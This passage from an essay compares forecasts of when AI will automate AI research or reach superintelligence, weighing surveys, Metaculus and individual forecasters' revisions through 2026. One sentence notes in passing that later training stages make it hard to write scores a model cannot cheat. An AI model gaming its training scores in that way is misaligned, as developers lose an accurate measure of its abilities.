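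Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected dozens of such forecasts in 2012 and found that people tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. Erdil's 2025 median of about 20 years is in the middle of that range, which is a reason to be wary of his date too.

A list of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because much the same predictions would have failed by now whether full automation was one year away or a hundred. And Simon had no measured trend to extend, whereas forecasters in 2026 have several.

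Measured trends do stall. The clock speed of desktop processors rose to about three gigahertz by the early 2000s and then nearly stopped rising, because faster chips overheated. Airliners cruise no faster today than in the 1960s. Internet revenue grew far more slowly after 2000. But computers kept improving after clock speeds stalled, because designers put more processors on each chip. A forecaster who expects one input to AI to stall still has to show that companies won't find a way around it.

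In Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil's written dialogue *AI Timelines* (2023), Erdil thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans rather than to trends. He argued that people are usually too optimistic about their projects, but nobody halves the slope of decades of steady improvement in chips for that reason.

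He is right about measured trends, but a date for full automation also depends on companies doing a lot of work that no trend measures. In the same dialogue, Kokotajlo admitted he had assumed that if there were a fast route to advanced AI, some company would eagerly take it. He thought correcting that mistake moved his date back by a few years, far less than it would take to reach 2045.

### Surveys and prediction platforms

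Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers, questioning people who had published at the leading conferences. In 2023 they asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 answer. They asked other participants when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116.

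These two questions describe almost the same event. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do the work of every occupation. The 69-year gap between the answers means that the wording affected them greatly, and a forecaster could use the same survey to support a date of 2047 or one in the next century.

Participants in the 2016 survey also expected the job of AI researcher to take longer to automate than truck driving, retail sales or surgery. They expected its automation decades after machines could do every task, which is inconsistent because AI research consists of tasks. People may find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own job. The same participants expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing that in 2022.

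According to Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, the combined forecasts from 2022 and 2023 have 80% intervals that run from years to centuries, and individual answers vary widely. Grace's participants are experts in building AI, but most have no forecasting record. They also answered before the first reasoning models appeared, so their dates are a poor guide to what researchers think in late 2026.

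The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to track how their views change. In the first results, from late 2025, the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. The panel gave about a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics. Patel recounts that AI solved one in 88 hours in autumn 2026. A single early success can't refute a 60% forecast, but this one came 14 years before the deadline.

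Over five years, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting website Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five, according to a chart that Ord reproduces. The forecast is for when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and to count, a system must also be able to assemble a model car by controlling a robot. AI could therefore take over all AI research without meeting the definition, so the Metaculus date may be too late for fully automated AI research.

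### Three forecasts from 2023

In their 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast the same milestone, when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. Since then they have mostly given dates for other milestones, so the later columns of the table show which way each person's views moved better than exactly how far.

| Forecaster | 2023 median for 99% of remote jobs | In between | November 2026 |
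|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | Early 2026: 2030, for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Cotra | 2036 | Spring 2026: early 2030, for parity in AI research | No new median; superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds |
| Erdil | 2063 | April 2025: 2045, for all remote work | 2040, for full automation |

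Kokotajlo and Cotra started from models that treat computing power as the main driver of AI progress. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think such a model had captured most of what mattered. He roughly agreed with Cotra if it had, but if it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AI this capable and expected it to take much longer.

A rough calculation shows how much of Erdil's 40-year median came from that second possibility. Suppose the computing-power model implied a 90% chance of arrival within 40 years. At 50% confidence in the model, that contributes 45 percentage points. A 40-year median requires a total of 50, so only five points could come from the cases in which the model was wrong. Erdil would therefore have put the chance of arrival within 40 years at about 10% in those cases. His late date came mostly from distrust of that kind of model, and he offered no rival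 model that predicted arrival in the 2060s.

In the dialogue, Erdil and Cotra both doubted that AI would soon get much better at transfer learning, the ability to use what it has learned in one area to master another quickly. Erdil saw this as a major reason AI would not speed up AI research much, but Cotra thought it could do so anyway if companies trained it directly on machine-learning engineering. METR's later finding that AI has probably caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace supports Cotra's view, since the same models still do badly at many ordinary jobs.

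Erdil has moved his date earlier with each new forecast, from 40 years away to 30, then 20, and now 14. A forecaster who has taken account of the evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way the next revision will go. Dates should slip a little later in quiet years, as the earliest possible dates pass, and occasionally jump earlier. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would move the date earlier one time in eight. This weakly suggests that his first date was too late or that he has been revising too cautiously.

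Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both later and earlier. In February 2026, progress was running behind *AI 2027*, and Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if it continued at the same pace, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Kokotajlo has now returned to 2027, but only for AI research. The 2023 forecast, whose median is late 2027, hasn't come true, and AI is still far from replacing 99% of remote workers.

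### Cotra's January forecast

Cotra has made a smaller forecast that is easier to score. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the best measured time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The leading model's time horizon was about five hours at the time of the prediction.

Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

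In November METR measured 27 hours, close to Cotra's January median and about a quarter of her March guess. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had switched to new, harder tasks by then and Cotra had warned that it might be unable to measure the true figure. But her January forecast, which she apologised for, may turn out to be better than her March one. Forecasters who have just been surprised can overcorrect, which is a reason for caution about the much larger revisions that followed METR's report on Anthropic.

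In her March essay, Cotra also challenges the idea that AI needs a time horizon of many years to run large projects. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but most software projects that take years consist of pieces that take a few weeks each. AI agents that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, with some planning and others doing the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

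### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks it is a mistake to argue over short versus long timelines, and that nearly everyone should have broad timelines. In early 2026 he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years, or about 2029 to 2126.

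Ord gives two reasons for keeping a wide range of dates. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and a forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that almost everyone whose forecast falls outside it is wrong. Ord argues that when two equally informed people disagree, the other person's judgment is better about half the time. The second is that the experts' own distributions are already wide. Even Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, had an 80% interval in early 2026 that ran from 2027 to after 2050. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, every 80% interval spans at least 50 years.

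Part of the apparent disagreement also comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. On Ord's numbers, transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Someone worried about the risks can then truthfully say that it might come very soon, and a sceptic that it will probably take longer.

The AI Futures Project's experience in 2026 supports Ord's warning against confidence. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the project's forecasters had changed their dates little and had become somewhat more confident because of better evidence. METR's report surprised them less than three months later.

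But Ord's argument relies on older evidence of disagreement. The three-way comparison, the Epoch AI summary and the surveys of researchers that he presents all date from 2022 or 2023. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians were 36 years apart in 2023 but about 13 years apart by November 2026, and some of the remaining gap exists because Kokotajlo's date is for automating AI research and Erdil's is for full automation.

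When Erdil and Kokotajlo debated that month, they discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Patel reports that Erdil put this at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. A forecaster who followed Ord's advice and gave both equal weight would arrive at 35% or more. Ord's own distribution gave a similar event only about a 10% chance before 2029, so his method produces a much earlier forecast with up-to-date inputs.

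Evidence of fast progress has less effect on the late end of a broad distribution. Suppose Anthropic's pace was four times as likely to double if transformative AI would arrive before 2029 as if it would arrive later. Ord's 10% probability of arrival before 2029 then rises to 40/(40 + 90), or 31%. If the probabilities of later dates shrink in proportion, the median moves from 2038 to about 2034 or 2035. The year by which arrival is 90% likely moves only to his original 87th percentile, which is still many decades away.

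Expert disagreement justifies keeping some probability on the 2040s and beyond, because a year of fast progress can't show how long the last and hardest tasks will take. But it is a poor reason to keep the same median after several of the experts have changed their forecasts.

### If nothing has arrived by 2033

In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term and reads it as a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

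Each time a term passes without the event, the forecaster removes that term's share and divides each remaining share by their total. If the event hasn't happened by January 2033, only the 13% and the 24% remain. They add up to 37%, so the new figures are 13/37, or 35%, and 24/37, or 65%.

| When it arrives | Early-2026 forecast | If nothing arrives by January 2029 | If nothing arrives by January 2033 |
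|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | – | – |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 33% | 65% |

A forecaster who started with a median of 2030 would then have a median after January 2037 without changing any belief about how AI works, so a person with short timelines now could reasonably have long ones in seven years.

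The calculation uses only the passage of time, but by 2033 the forecaster would also know what had caused the delay. If AI had stopped improving despite heavy spending, the forecast date should move later than the table implies. If a treaty had halted training, the delay would be weak evidence of how hard the remaining problems were.

Kokotajlo's forecast has also moved earlier since Ord wrote. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now give this kind of AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, so even the bottom of their range is above the 28% he had given for the whole of the current term. If his figure for this term rose to 60% and the other three shrank in proportion, the last two columns of the table would stay the same, because the later shares would keep the same ratios. But the chance of reaching January 2033 without such AI would fall from 37% to about 21%. Reaching that date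 without it would therefore be more surprising, and a stronger sign that something was wrong with the forecast itself.

### Forecasters who moved in 2026

Ryan Greenblatt has changed direction within a year. He lowered his odds of very early automation in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which Redwood Research published in August 2025. He thought that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that fully automating AI research before then would probably require a breakthrough well above the trend.

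By spring 2026 he had nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%. His main error was underestimating AI on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but he wrote for Redwood Research that it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times.

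Greenblatt's median for parity in AI research, when AI contributes more than people do, was early 2031. He didn't choose an earlier date because most research at AI companies either needs expensive experiments or depends on judgement, which he saw improving considerably more slowly than other skills. In one of his tests, AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. On a difficult AI research task, it made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas.

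Patel used to be one of the better-known doubters. In 2025 his median date for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person was 2032, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later it was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Ord argued that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts much of this but thinks it matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes models better. Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers already had several of the ideas behind it, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it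 two years earlier. If most advances are like this, a tireless AI that has read everything could find many of them.

Others objected that the hard part is deciding what to measure. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. This is only a partial answer, because predicting text measures the first stage of training, and much of the recent progress came from later stages, where developers find it harder to write a score that a model can't cheat.

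Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has also shortened his timelines. Wiblin quotes him as writing in March 2026 that events were at around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, and that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". By November, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

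The fact that so many people moved to earlier dates together is weaker support for those dates than it may seem, because they were reacting to much of the same evidence. METR's report was the largest single piece. Mowshowitz thinks many of them were catching up. He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had described their faster pace months earlier, and that nobody should have needed METR to believe them. He also worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

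### Those who still expect longer

Erdil remains the clearest example of a forecaster with a late median who takes the recent evidence seriously. He expects AI to keep improving, and thinks that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is, because he thinks there is still too little evidence for one.

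In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Lambert (2026) gives a social explanation for the short dates. He argues that the competitive culture of the San Francisco laboratories amplifies every worry, and notes that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when predicted. This is a fair reason to discount the mood inside the laboratories, but it doesn't explain a measured change in the rate of progress, which METR published seven weeks later.

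Ramez Naam predicted the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people did, according to the introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, so he is harder to dismiss as someone who underestimates exponential growth. He still doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and his strongest evidence is the slow growth in OpenAI's time horizon on its own research tasks.

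In January 2026, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said that full automation of AI research would shock him in 2027 and begin to feel plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he moved both estimates a year earlier, so 2028 became plausible. He still saw a very real chance that takeoff would last until the mid-2030s, for four reasons.

Nobody knows how broad AI's skills have to be before it can improve itself without people. It might need insights as good as the most gifted researchers', or it might manage with mediocre ability in some parts of the job if it is fast enough and runs in enough copies. METR's report doesn't settle this, because AI can speed up research before it can do the whole job.

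Current models may also lack something essential that existing methods are bad at teaching. Wiblin's suggestions are learning from few examples, coping with very unfamiliar situations, and original insight. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it did so by trying the possible approaches one at a time. Wiblin said in July that he was a little surprised AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. Within about three months it had solved the Millennium Prize problem. This shows how much AI can do without flashes of insight, though it isn't proof that AI has them.

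His third reason is that training on tasks with checkable answers may not help much with messier work. Andon Labs, which tests AI by letting it run real businesses, had an AI manage a café in Stockholm. The AI arranged electricity and broadband and hired two baristas. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café couldn't cook them, and in two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On a new benchmark of month-long office projects, the best model met every requirement in about 3% of tasks.

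AI is getting better at poorly defined work, which Wiblin describes as going from catastrophic failure to mere failure. Nobody can yet say whether it is improving faster or slower at this work than at well-defined tasks, because there is no common scale for the two. A 2045 forecast depends on the gap in performance between them lasting for many years. If the gap is closing, the measured trends in software will be a reasonable guide to progress on the rest of the job, with some delay.

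Wiblin's last reason is that automating AI research might not speed up progress much at first. If experiments need scarce chips, Anthropic could replace all its staff with AI and only double its rate of progress, though he thinks a tenfold or twentyfold gain is also possible. A small gain could delay superintelligence but not the automation of research, so only his first three reasons are relevant to when research is automated. Wiblin's argument extends only to the mid-2030s, so a forecaster who predicts 2045 has to account for about ten more years.
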